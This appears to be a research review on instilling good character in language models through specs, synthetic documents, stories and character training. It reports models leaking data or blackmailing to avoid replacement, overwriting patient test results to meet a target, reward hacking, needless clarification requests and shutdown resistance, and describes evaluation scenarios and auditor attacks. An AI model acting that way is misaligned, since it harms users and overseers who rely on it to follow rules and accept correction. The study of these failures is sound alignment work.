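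Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added many subrules, making it about as long as the second. The researchers used equal amounts of training text for all three. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules.

They differed more in how models reasoned about the rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm, which is called policy misuse. For example, a model with a rule to protect its company's interests might decide that being replaced would damage those interests, and conclude that the rule requires it to prevent this by leaking data.

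| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

Explaining a rule could reduce policy misuse by letting the model check its reading of the rule against the rule's purpose. If the model knows that the rule exists to keep people in control of the company's decisions, it is less able to treat the rule as permission to override them. A subrule might forbid leaking data to prevent a replacement, but the model could still misread the rule in some other way. Explanations clearly reduced misuse more than subrules did in Qwen2.5, while Qwen3 seldom misused its rules after either was added.

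In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) adapted the same specs for a different training method, in which a newer Qwen model writes moral dilemmas, answers them while referring to the spec, and learns from the answers it judges best. They added principles about helpfulness to the versions with explained values and with subrules. These two versions worked about equally well, while a version that listed only the titles of the principles reduced misconduct less. This suggests that a spec needs detail, but that the detail does not have to include reasons.

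The researchers also tested a version that explained the values but left out the principles about helpfulness. This version reduced misconduct the most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 77 to 67 out of 100. A spec that only explains the dangers of acting badly may therefore make a model less useful.

Giving a reason for a rule sometimes seems to make little difference. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on the same rules with and without a reason for following them. They found little difference in misconduct, honesty or how often the models argued that a rule didn't apply. But the reason they gave was America's interests. They justified the rule against helping people cause harm, for instance, on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

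Preserving trust in American AI is a weak reason for refusing to do harm in secret, since nobody would lose trust unless they found out. Li and colleagues' explanations dealt with the fears and excuses that their evaluation was likely to provoke, which may be why those explanations helped more. Khursheed and colleagues trained each version of their model only once, so they could also have missed a small benefit.

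Even when a reason helps, its content may not account for the whole effect. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a small Qwen model to put its final answer in a box, using only mathematics problems. The model then boxed 10% of its answers to questions on other subjects. When each training reply began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed 95%. But replacing that sentence with one that only described the question as part of a larger set of problems still produced 63%, and the researchers cannot explain why. A comparison between explained and unexplained examples should therefore include a third group with irrelevant text in place of the explanation.

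### What this means for stories

If the cheese result holds for larger models, a developer has to choose exemplars that behave well and also make clear what is good about their behaviour. This is part of Kant's objection to learning from examples alone. A story in which an AI helps install its successor could teach respect for human decisions, but it could equally teach a preference for newer technology or a general habit of giving way.

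A story can state a character's reasons, as Anthropic's short stories did, and its plot can also rule out other interpretations. For instance, if an AI helps a successor that is slower and less capable, it can hardly be doing so because it prefers newer technology. An essay could make the same point by stating the principle and explaining it. Li and colleagues' results support giving a model an interpretation, but they do not show whether a story or an essay conveys it better.

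The closest evidence comes from Baines and colleagues' invented world of trading voyages, where worked examples of two charter clauses taught a model more than descriptions did. They also compared worked examples with descriptions for the whole charter. About half of their usual documents worked through a particular case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. One worked example is a memo about a terminal operator who gave a voyage to the wrong crew. It compares the records of four crews, shows which one should have got the voyage under the charter, and reports that a supervisor corrected the assignment.

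The researchers trained one 12-billion-parameter model on both kinds of document and another on the same amount of general description alone. After finetuning on examples consistent with both following the charter and saving money, the model trained on both kinds followed the charter 65% of the time when a cheaper crew was available, compared with 37% for the model trained only on descriptions and 22% for one trained on neither. However, the memo is hardly a story about character, because the operator just makes a mistake and nobody has to give anything up to follow the charter.

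## Google DeepMind's attempt to instil good traits in Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tried combining documents and worked examples on a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), team members Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda describe how they adapted model spec midtraining for the model. They also report their failures, including many weeks of work in which training on documents brought no benefit.

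The team had a reason to focus on the early stages of training. An earlier Google DeepMind post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, compared two finished Gemini models with versions given only pretraining and supervised finetuning (SFT), which is training on example conversations. Each model's two versions behaved very similarly on safety tests, so reinforcement learning seemed to have added little to Gemini's character. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. The new experiment also left out reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether the traits would last through it.

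### Documents and conversations

Both kinds of training data started from a short list of traits the team wanted Gemini to have. The documents were imitation Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers from a world in which Gemini already has these traits. In an email, for instance, an engineer might tell a colleague that Gemini refused to approve a safety test it had not run.

The conversations showed the traits directly. Each consisted of one message and one answer, in the style of Anthropic's difficult advice. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote them in several steps:

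1. It takes one trait, invents a situation in which the trait would matter, and turns the situation into a user's message.
2. It checks that the message is realistic. The team found it helpful to include a model's ordinary answer at this point, because a message that platitudes could answer needed more detail.
3. It answers the message with the trait described in its system prompt. Its instructions are to show the trait without exaggerating it or mentioning the description.
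4. In a separate conversation, it rewrites the answer to fit the trait more closely.
5. An automatic grader removes unrealistic or poor answers, and another filter removes messages that are nearly the same.

As Anthropic had done, the team deleted the system prompts before training.

### Results on four unfamiliar tests

The team chose four tests that differed from these short exchanges:

- In the delusion test, Gemini plays a therapist. Another model plays a client with worsening delusions and tries to make the therapist confirm them.
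- In the constraint test, Gemini works as an agent with tools and can meet a performance target by breaking a rule.
- In the agentic misalignment evaluation, it is the company's email agent.
- In the audit, another model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate one of the traits. Before each turn, this auditor decides whether to press harder, ease off or try something else.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the constraint test. In one scenario, an AI must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, or the trial may be cancelled. The database contains 55 patients, but 25 have a test result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. One model treated these results as probable typing errors and overwrote all 25.

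Training on conversations improved Gemini's results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. Training on documents improved most of the results, and often added to the benefit of the conversations. Gemini's general ability stayed about the same.

A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the conversations, even though it broke constraints in 43.8% of runs on the original benchmark. When its instructions included a trait and it had a chance to rewrite, its answers improved another model's conduct.

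The audit is a weaker test of generalisation than the other three because the team used it to guide improvements to the training. They preferred it for this purpose because an auditor that keeps changing its approach is harder to overfit than a fixed set of scenarios.

Tests with tools were also easy to misread. The new conversations contained no tool use, and some early models became worse at using tools. A model that cannot use a tool may invent an excuse for not doing the task, which looks like a principled refusal. Mixing the new conversations with Gemini's ordinary finetuning data helped prevent this loss of skill. The team suspects that training on the documents before finetuning, when the model had no chat skills to lose, also helped.

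Google DeepMind's researchers also tried training on pairs of answers, one written with the trait description and one without it. This sometimes worked slightly better than ordinary finetuning, but it was harder to keep stable, and they do not recommend it.

### How sensible examples teach a bad habit

To teach "appropriate agency", one of the traits, the team wrote conversations in which the AI responded to an unclear request by asking what the user meant. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?"

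Suppose a model is trained on a thousand unclear questions, and in each example the AI asks for clarification. The model could predict every answer correctly by learning to ask only when a question is unclear, or by learning to always ask. Always asking is easier to learn because it doesn't require judging whether a question is clear. Training rewards correct prediction, so these examples don't favour the more careful rule. Adding a thousand clear questions with direct answers would favour it, because a model that always asks would get all of those wrong.

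The team thinks the same thing happened with its documents, since the scenarios were all chosen to give Gemini a natural opportunity to show a trait. It did not test this explanation, but finetuning experiments support it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied the open model Tülu 3, whose training data included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The answers in the data correctly denied these premises, but Tülu 3 learned to deny true ones too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

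The researchers then trained models with different numbers of these examples. False denials became less common when the researchers removed examples or added correctly answered questions about real inventions. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

A model can also connect a behaviour with an irrelevant detail. When a prompt used formal language, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code that nobody had asked for. The formal word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset.

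Collections of exemplary stories are especially prone to this problem, because writers look for plots in which good character matters. A model trained on too many of them might answer a question about train times with a reflection on honesty. Adding stories in which the same AI just looks up the train time could help, much as the questions about real inventions helped Tülu 3.

### Stock openings

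Nobody can find a pattern like this by checking examples one at a time. The team therefore developed a procedure for examining a whole dataset before training:

1. A language model reads several batches of examples and lists the structures, phrases and behaviours that recur in each.
2. The procedure merges these lists and keeps only the patterns that appeared in more than one.
3. An automatic grader counts how often each remaining pattern occurs in a larger sample, using both a loose and a strict definition.

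The team used it to investigate a model that was doing worse on the delusion test. Many of the training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this habit led Gemini to accept the client's beliefs too.

To find out, they removed the conversations with validating openings and trained the model again. In a separate run, they removed answers whose first sentence directly agreed or disagreed with the user's premise. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20% of the data. Filtering reduced validating openings in the model's answers from 26% to 20%, and openings that directly agreed or disagreed from 52% to 41%.

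On the delusion test, both filtered models did about as well as the model trained on all the conversations, and all three did much better than a model trained on none of them. Gemini had therefore learned a style that did not show up in its test score, and filtering weakened that style without making the model's conduct worse.

The team takes this as some evidence against its suspicion that validating openings encourage delusions. The evidence is weak, however, because filtering reduced these openings by only six percentage points, to a fifth of the model's answers. That reduction may be too small to affect the score even if the suspicion is correct.

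The team had already seen habits persist despite filtering. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, Google DeepMind researchers finetuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. Flash learned to blackmail in a version of the agentic misalignment scenario when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers were the ones originally used to train Olmo.

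The researchers traced much of the difference to 540 prompts that led to role-play. Replacing Pro's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect, perhaps because the remaining answers contained milder forms of the same behaviour. This suggests that developers who find an unwanted pattern in a dataset should replace the affected examples with better ones instead of just deleting them.

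The choice of model to write training examples can affect the trained model's behaviour, even when the writer's instructions are harmless. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared examples that Gemini and Claude produced from the same tasks and benign instructions. Models trained on Gemini's examples leaked information in 15.5% of runs and those trained on Claude's in 11.0%, compared with 4.6% for the baseline. Blackmail remained close to zero in both cases.

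### Knowing the traits without acting on them

The DeepMind team also measured how well its models knew the traits by asking open questions such as "What are three important values?" A grader scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 for how closely it matched the list. Training on documents raised these scores much more than training on conversations did, but conversations improved conduct more reliably. Early models trained on documents could recall the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation, so a developer who relied on these scores would have concluded far too early that the documents were working.

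Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had similar trouble with implanted facts. Its *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that models could answer direct questions about a fact and then ignore it during a task. The researchers think the task did not prompt the models to recall the fact. For example, a document about European regulators preferring cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrites a piece of software, but a document about the rules for rewriting that kind of software might.

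Writing documents closer to the task often helped Apollo's models use what they had learned. This is practical when developers know the task in advance, but good character also has to guide a model in situations nobody foresaw.

Training a model to follow some rules may even make it follow others less. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then finetuned the models on code that demonstrated four of the rules. The models followed those four more often and the other four less often. Conversations that demonstrate only some of a developer's chosen traits could likewise weaken the rest.

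Even thorough questioning can fail to reveal the problem. In debates, the model in *Shallow Beliefs* kept defending its approval of reward hacking, and it judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores (higher is worse) ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without being trained on the documents.

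Some failures appear only in longer conversations. Testing whether a model abandons its view when a user objects requires at least one more user turn after the model's first answer. The model's earlier answers also become part of the text it continues. A therapist who has already called a client's theory about prime numbers fascinating will find it harder to object convincingly when the client decides to sell the house to promote it.

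*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) reports that safer models often used the relationship they had built with a deluded user to intervene, and took responsibility for their earlier mistakes. Short tests can therefore underestimate how dangerous some models are and miss the strengths of others.

The new training conversations each contained only one answer, so Gemini's improvement in longer conversations is good evidence that it learned more than a style. They also contained no tool use, so its improvement on tests with tools is further evidence of this.

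### Plots the team learned to avoid

While searching the documents for repeated patterns, the team also found a common plot in which a character criticises Gemini for something it did, then realises that Gemini was right. The team calls this a "conversion arc" and thinks it gave the model a mixed signal. One possible reason is that a model learns from every sentence, and much of such a story describes Gemini as frustrating.

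Gemini could also learn from the plot that people who object to an AI's decisions are usually mistaken, which would be a poor lesson for an AI that is supposed to accept correction. In a better story, the critic might turn out to be right and Gemini might change its plan.

The team also told its writing model to avoid "propaganda", meaning text that praises Gemini in corporate marketing language without showing what it did to deserve it. In Apollo's documents, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times, so its researchers gave the writing model a list of names and phrases to avoid and supplied random names.

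Before writing DeepMind's more successful documents, the model had to decide which trait each document would show, what Gemini would do because of it, and how the reader would learn why the action showed the trait. For instance, somebody might quote Gemini's explanation, or the consequences might make the reason clear. Working from a short list of traits had produced documents that forced traits into situations where they did not belong, so the version of the list that worked best explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them.

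These lessons about documents are the team's impressions, since the successful and unsuccessful collections differed in many ways and the team generally did not test the changes separately. The plots to avoid may also depend on which model writes the documents, because the team guesses that different models tend to write badly in different ways.

The recommendation to criticise and rewrite every draft has better support, at least for conversations, because Kutasov and colleagues found that rewriting answers was essential to their advice data. The DeepMind team advises developers on a small budget to save their best model for this step.

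Rewriting may not make documents look more authentic, however. After Slocum and colleagues repeatedly revised their documents, an untrained copy of Llama rated them about as artificial as before, and Claude rated them as more artificial. Training Llama on documents it had rated as artificial still changed its beliefs, so a document may not have to look authentic to have an effect.

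## Which characters a model takes after

Google DeepMind's documents were about Gemini, and most of Geodesic's and Anthropic's were about AI systems, but most characters in a model's training text are human. *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, tested whether the Assistant also takes on the traits of human characters, and which characters influence it most.

The researchers used a language model to write thousands of very short stories in which one person asks for advice and another gives it. The model wrote the dialogue first and then added narration around it, so the researchers could change how the narrator described the characters without changing what the characters said. Names, settings and subjects varied, but one kind of character always had the same distinctive trait.

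They then finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, on the stories. In most experiments, each training example was a chat in which a user asked for a story without mentioning the trait, and the Assistant wrote it. Most tests were ordinary conversations about other subjects, with another model playing the user. To show the trait in these conversations, the Assistant had to carry it over from a story about two people to its own behaviour as an AI.

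### Preferences shown through body language

In one story, Shan asks Reese for help with a spreadsheet. Reese's fingers stop mid-keystroke, but Reese agrees to help and gives correct instructions. In another, Mai's hands settle on the keyboard like a pianist's. Neither character says whether they like spreadsheets. Two language models checked the narration, and the researchers discarded any story in which either model found a stated preference.

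The researchers made three sets of 4,000 stories. In one set, the helpers' body language suggested they liked working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. In another it suggested the reverse, and in the third it suggested nothing. The researchers trained copies of Kimi on each set and asked the copies to choose between pairs of tasks. The table shows the average probability of choosing the first task in each pair.

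| Stories used in training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

No story mentioned logic puzzles or comforting films, so the model had learned something broader than an attitude to spreadsheets. The liking for spreadsheets spread to logic puzzles much more than the dislike did.

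A second experiment replaced the tasks with Latin and botany. Models trained on helpers who seemed to like Latin chose it 81% of the time, compared with 22% for models trained on helpers who seemed to dislike it. The preference extended strongly to Ancient Greek over zoology (84% and 28%) and less strongly to codes over mushrooms (70% and 50%).

The result for GPT-4.1 was less clear. Its probability of choosing spreadsheets rose from 24% to 67% when the helpers seemed to like them, and fell to 19% when they seemed not to. Neutral stories also made it much less likely to choose spreadsheets, so the helpers' dislike may not have caused the fall.

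These results bear on Anthropic's stories about calm, psychologically healthy AIs. Kutasov and colleagues believed that describing the AI's feelings was important but had not tested this separately. In the spreadsheet stories, the helpers gave good advice whatever they seemed to feel about the task, but the narrated feelings still changed the model's choices. However, the model only had to answer with a letter, which is more like filling in a questionnaire than doing the work, so a model might choose a letter that suggests calm and still act panicked when someone replaces it.

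### A small share of harmful stories

A trait can transfer even if it conflicts with the Assistant's training and appears in very few stories. The researchers varied how many of the 6,000 stories showed a helper giving harmful advice after an insult. When only 100 stories (1.7%) did, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who insulted it, compared with 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. Neither model gave harmful advice to polite users.

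Some of that 16% may come from a model giving in to an angry user who seems to reject its safe advice. The researchers therefore ran another test in which the insult was unrelated to the advice. In this test, training on 100 harmful stories had no clear effect on GPT-4.1, but training on 2,000 did. Kimi gave more unsafe advice after training on only 100.

The small percentage also needs context. Nobody insults the helper in the harmless stories, so every insult in the training data led to harmful advice. Ordinary text contains plenty of people who stay decent when somebody is rude to them, and those examples might weaken the association between insults and harmful advice.

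### Bees and crows

The researchers put two rival kinds of character in the same training set to compare their influence. In one story, John asks Alex for comments on a draft and tells him not to edit it. Alex, who is friendly and helpful, agrees and then starts talking about how bees communicate. In the rival stories, a dismissive character who is told not to do something starts talking about crows.

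Each kind of character appeared in 4,000 stories, half of which contained no such instruction and no animals. The researchers chose pointless habits because a model that suddenly mentions bees almost certainly learned the habit from the stories. They also trained models with the animals swapped, in case bees were easier to learn than crows.

When a user told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. Characters who resemble the Assistant influence it more, which the researchers call the affinity effect. Sarcastic helpers and helpers who seemed kind but gave harmful advice also had less influence than polite ones.

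A character's role mattered as well as their manner. The Assistant adopted a polite adviser's habit about 30% of the time, and the habit of an equally polite person seeking advice about 20% of the time. People also seem to learn more from exemplars they can relate to, as Han and colleagues found with Korean students.

The affinity effect does not depend on the character being good. When a system prompt told the same models to be sarcastic or dismissive, they more often showed the habits of the sarcastic or dismissive characters. They had learned both habits and connected each with a kind of person. When the prompt described a saboteur or a peer, the effect was weaker and consisted mostly of the models showing the helpful character's habit less often.

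In another experiment, the rival character was sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended each reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt, the model generally showed more of the rival's habit and less of the ordinary helper's.

The effect also appears in a model that has not been through post-training. The researchers trained a base model on the stories without the chat format, then gave it sample dialogues to establish a character. A helpful assistant took more from the helpful characters in the stories, while a bored, sarcastic friend called Fred took more from the sarcastic and dismissive ones.

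Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under unfamiliar names, and the affinity effect suggests that personality could matter too. If a model learns restraint from stories about gentle, courteous characters, it may show less restraint when a business tells it to be sarcastic. The experiments tested habits such as mentioning bees, so someone would need to repeat them with a virtue to find out whether this happens.

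### Characters from elite universities

The researchers used the affinity effect to look for features of the Assistant that are less obvious than helpfulness and politeness. They associated some helpers with elite universities such as Yale and others with less prestigious ones such as Wichita State. A helper might wear a university sweatshirt or drink from a university mug, but the university played no part in the plot.

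The stories had a placeholder for the university's name, which the researchers filled in only at the end, so the two groups of stories did not differ systematically in tone, dialogue or quality of advice. When the other person said they were confused, helpers from one group began making comparisons with otters, and helpers from the other with octopuses.

GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the others' habit in 21.7%. The elite helpers also had more influence in every variation with other animals or a different amount of narration, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Kimi showed a similar difference in two of three training set-ups, but no clear difference in the third, which adjusted the model more at each step.

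Perhaps the Assistant resembles these characters only because it knows a lot about technical subjects. Post-training might also have favoured such a character because it gave better answers. ChatGPT often names MIT when asked where it would have gone to university, which fits either explanation. Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility made little difference to whether a model believed a claim, which is evidence against a third explanation, that models trust prestigious people more.

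A speaker's university also affected which moral views the model adopted. The researchers wrote 6,000 stories in which one person argues for giving priority either to protecting future generations or to people alive today. In one set, all the future-focused speakers came from elite universities and all the present-focused speakers came from non-elite ones. A second set reversed this, and a third assigned universities at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 then took the future-focused side.

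| Stories used in training | Open questions | Choices between charities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite speakers favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite speakers favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

On the open questions, the stories had a large effect only when elite speakers favoured the future. On the charity questions, those stories had hardly more effect than stories with universities assigned at random, which raised future-focused choices by 53 percentage points, to 69%. The random collection contained equal numbers of stories for each side. That balance might explain a move towards 50%, since GPT-4.1 started out strongly in favour of the present, but not a rise well past it. The researchers saw similar shifts after training on neutral stories in other experiments.

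A developer therefore cannot assume that training on a balanced collection will leave a model's views unchanged. The shift is also a reason to include a model trained on other stories as a control, which Anthropic's first experiment with fiction lacked.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model offers one explanation of how characters in text could influence the Assistant. It treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. If training rewards a certain reply to a certain prompt, we should ask what sort of character would give that reply, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In its simplest form, this is Bayes' rule:

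P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character)

The last term is the probability that the model assigned to the character beforehand. Suppose a model initially assigns a 95% probability to the Assistant being honest and 5% to it being malicious. It then trains on code with a hidden security flaw, which an honest programmer would write 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.0095 for honest and 0.025 for malicious, so the probability of a malicious Assistant rises to 0.025/0.0345, or about 72%.

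This could explain emergent misalignment, since a person who secretly puts flaws in code is more likely to mean harm in other situations. It could also explain why a model trained to use archaic bird names, an example Marks and colleagues discuss, began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century and stated that the United States has 38 states. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training examples, the model does not become broadly misaligned. The researchers compare this with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. However, they consider Bayes' rule too simple to describe all of finetuning.

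Models' internal features also provide evidence. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features that become active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening one of these features made the Assistant behave the same way. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

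More recently, Sofroniew and colleagues extracted patterns for emotions from stories about people and used them to change the Assistant's preferences. Lu and colleagues found that models represent the Assistant near helpful, professional kinds of people, and that the same region already exists before post-training. This fits the affinity effect well. But Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, which would make the evidence for shared representations look stronger than it is.

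Grosse and colleagues had earlier estimated which pretraining documents most influenced a reply in which the Assistant said it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a human struggling to survive in the desert. So even if a developer removed every story about a machine resisting shutdown, a model might still learn to resist it from other text, such as accounts of people trying to stay alive.

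When Marks and colleagues posted their account on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that it explained results only after they were known. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the account could also have explained the opposite result, that training on such code left models harmless. One of the researchers replied that the code in the experiment did not look careless, because there was no apparent reason for its flaws. The commenter still wanted surprising predictions made in advance, but admitted that the bird names were harder to dismiss.

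### Matching internal states

*Story Imprinting* presents a different difficulty for the persona selection model. A third-person story about Alex is not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. Pretraining text is also unlikely to contain a familiar kind of person who starts talking about bees when told not to do something. The AI model seems to have attached a new habit to a kind of character, rather than selecting a character that already had it.

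The researchers explain this by comparing the model's internal state just after Alex hears the instruction with its state just after a user gives the Assistant a similar one. Training on the stories teaches the model to follow the first state with a remark about bees. If the second state is similar enough to the first, the model will tend to make the same kind of remark in the chat. A friendly, helpful conversation beforehand makes the two states more alike, and a dismissive one makes them less alike.

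On this account, how a character behaves might matter more than whether it is human or an AI. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. If that result holds up, developers could use a far wider range of role models than fiction about AI provides.

The researchers do not specify how to measure the similarity between states. Without an independent measure, they can infer that two states are similar only from the fact that a habit transferred, which leaves their explanation also open to the LessWrong commenter's objection. Their experiment with the sarcastic character who ends replies in French partly answers this, because it tested and mostly confirmed the prediction that a closer resemblance would produce more transfer.

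The two explanations are compatible, because a model needs some idea of a helpful person before it can associate a habit with one. But they have different implications for stories. If training only selects among characters the model already knows, the model should take on an exemplar's traits together, so stories about a kind character should also encourage other virtues. If training can instead attach almost any behaviour to a kind character, making the character kind does little to stop the model from learning whatever other behaviour the writer includes.

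### Whether the model only matched words

A simpler explanation would be that the word "crow" often follows the word "don't" in the stories, so the model repeats the pattern. This would make story imprinting a matter of surface style. Several results count against it:

- Insults and harmful advice took different forms in different stories, and the test conversations were about new subjects.
- No helper in the spreadsheet stories stated a preference, so the model had no statement to copy when it chose a task.
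- The instruction not to do something never came at the start of a story's dialogue, but the habit still appeared when a user gave that instruction in their first message, though less often.
- With rival characters, the same instruction led to both bees and crows, and which one the model mentioned depended on the character it was playing.

Tone could partly explain the last point. Helpful characters and the Assistant both write politely, so the model might link bees with a polite tone rather than with a helpful person. The university experiment is harder to explain this way, because the researchers assigned the university names after writing the stories, and tone could not reliably distinguish the two groups.

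So the Assistant learned something more abstract than wording, but that doesn't mean it learned a disposition as strong as good character requires. Even the habits that transferred best often appeared in only about half of the conversations, and changing the system prompt could replace one habit with another.

The effect may also be much weaker in realistic training, where stories make up a small part of the text. Simple triggered habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chats. But when they trained the base model on rival characters in a mixture more like pretraining data, much less of the characters' behaviour transferred. The results are therefore a better guide to finetuning on a concentrated set of stories than to scattering a few thousand stories through pretraining data.

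### Choosing the characters

The affinity effect suggests that when people write or select training stories, their choice of character may matter as much as the virtue the character displays. An honest adviser who is patient and well informed should have more influence on the Assistant than an equally honest but bad-tempered one. The character's role may matter too, since a helper who only gave advice had more influence than one who also asked questions as a peer. Geodesic's retelling of *Huckleberry Finn* cast its good AI as a travelling companion, which could be another reason those novels had so little effect.

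Writers need to take the same care with villains. A story about a sneering blackmailer should have little influence on the default Assistant, though it might influence a sneering persona. A story about a courteous expert who occasionally deceives people for their own good is probably more dangerous, because the Assistant resembles the expert. Leaving out villains would not remove this risk, since the writer may regard the expert as the hero.

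Admirable characters can also pass on smaller unwanted traits. Suppose the AI in every story accepts its replacement gracefully but sighs whenever somebody gives it routine paperwork. A model could learn both to accept replacement and to dislike paperwork, much as a pupil who copies Leopold Socha might take on his possessiveness along with his courage. Writers can reduce the risk by varying everything about their exemplars except the virtue. If some love paperwork and others find it dull, neither attitude will always accompany good conduct.

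Writers could also test their characters before producing a full collection. They might give each candidate a different harmless habit, such as mentioning otters or octopuses, train a model on a small batch of stories and see which habit it picks up. The character with the most influence would be the best choice to display the virtue. A small test would cost far less than discovering after a full training run that the hero had not influenced the model.

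Reading the stories one at a time will not catch every problem. The spreadsheet stories had passed a filter for stated preferences, and none of them looks like a lesson on its own, but together they changed the model's choices. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

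Developers therefore also have to examine the trained model. They could look for changes in the patterns of activity that, according to Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, control a model's character traits. But a check during ordinary conversation might miss a trait that appears only in special circumstances. For example, the GPT-4.1 models that gave harmful advice after an insult gave almost none to polite users.

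Later training on good behaviour can hide such a trait without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions only 0.1% of the time. But when a system prompt made the setting resemble the original coding examples, it still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. A developer who has trained a model on stories should therefore test it in situations that resemble their plots, including plots in which a character behaves badly.

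## Character training without stories

Developers usually give the Assistant its character in post-training, by having the model practise a set of traits and reinforcing the answers that show them. This is called character training. Stories are worth adding only if they give a model something character training does not.

### From ten sentences to a persona

Companies have published few details of their methods, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built and released one of their own. They begin with a constitution of about ten sentences in the first person. The one for a humorous assistant includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The training then goes as follows:

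1. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a range of questions in character.
2. The model in training answers the same questions without seeing the constitution.
3. Direct preference optimisation makes the teacher's answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely.
4. The model, now partly in character, writes 10,000 reflections on itself. One prompt asks for a Wikipedia-style biography that covers its beliefs and values.
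5. It also holds 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides.
6. The researchers finetune it on these 12,000 texts.

The last three steps are meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For instance, a version of Llama with a relaxed persona wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to adopt each of 11 personas. Most personas mainly affect how the model talks, such as by making it sarcastic, poetic or over-apologetic. Three have more to do with values: one puts humanity's flourishing first, one loves all living beings, and one hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

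Because models' self-descriptions are unreliable, the researchers measured which traits models chose to show. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had chosen, and then gave it an ordinary user message. Another model judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits to calculate each trait's Elo rating, a system also used to rank chess players. A trait gains points when a model chooses it over another, and more if the other has a high rating.

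Training on the loving constitution made the three models much more alike. The average correlation between their rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. They also chose traits such as arrogance less often, although the constitution describes only traits the assistant should have. But choosing a tone requires no sacrifice. GLM 4.5 Air was also both the teacher and the judge, so it may have favoured answers like its own.

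### Trying to make the model drop its character

The researchers then told the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. They worded this instruction in eight ways and added it to 500 prompts. They used a classifier to predict the persona from each answer.

They compared the trained models with models given a persona in two other ways. Some had only a system prompt, and these often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Others had activation steering, which Li, Chen and colleagues had used to reduce toxicity. Steering preserved personas much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. On average, the trained models kept their personas best.

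Steering could also make answers less coherent. When asked about vaccines, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced a rant in capital letters and very long hyphenated words. In paired comparisons, a judge found the trained models' answers more coherent than the steered ones 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the model.

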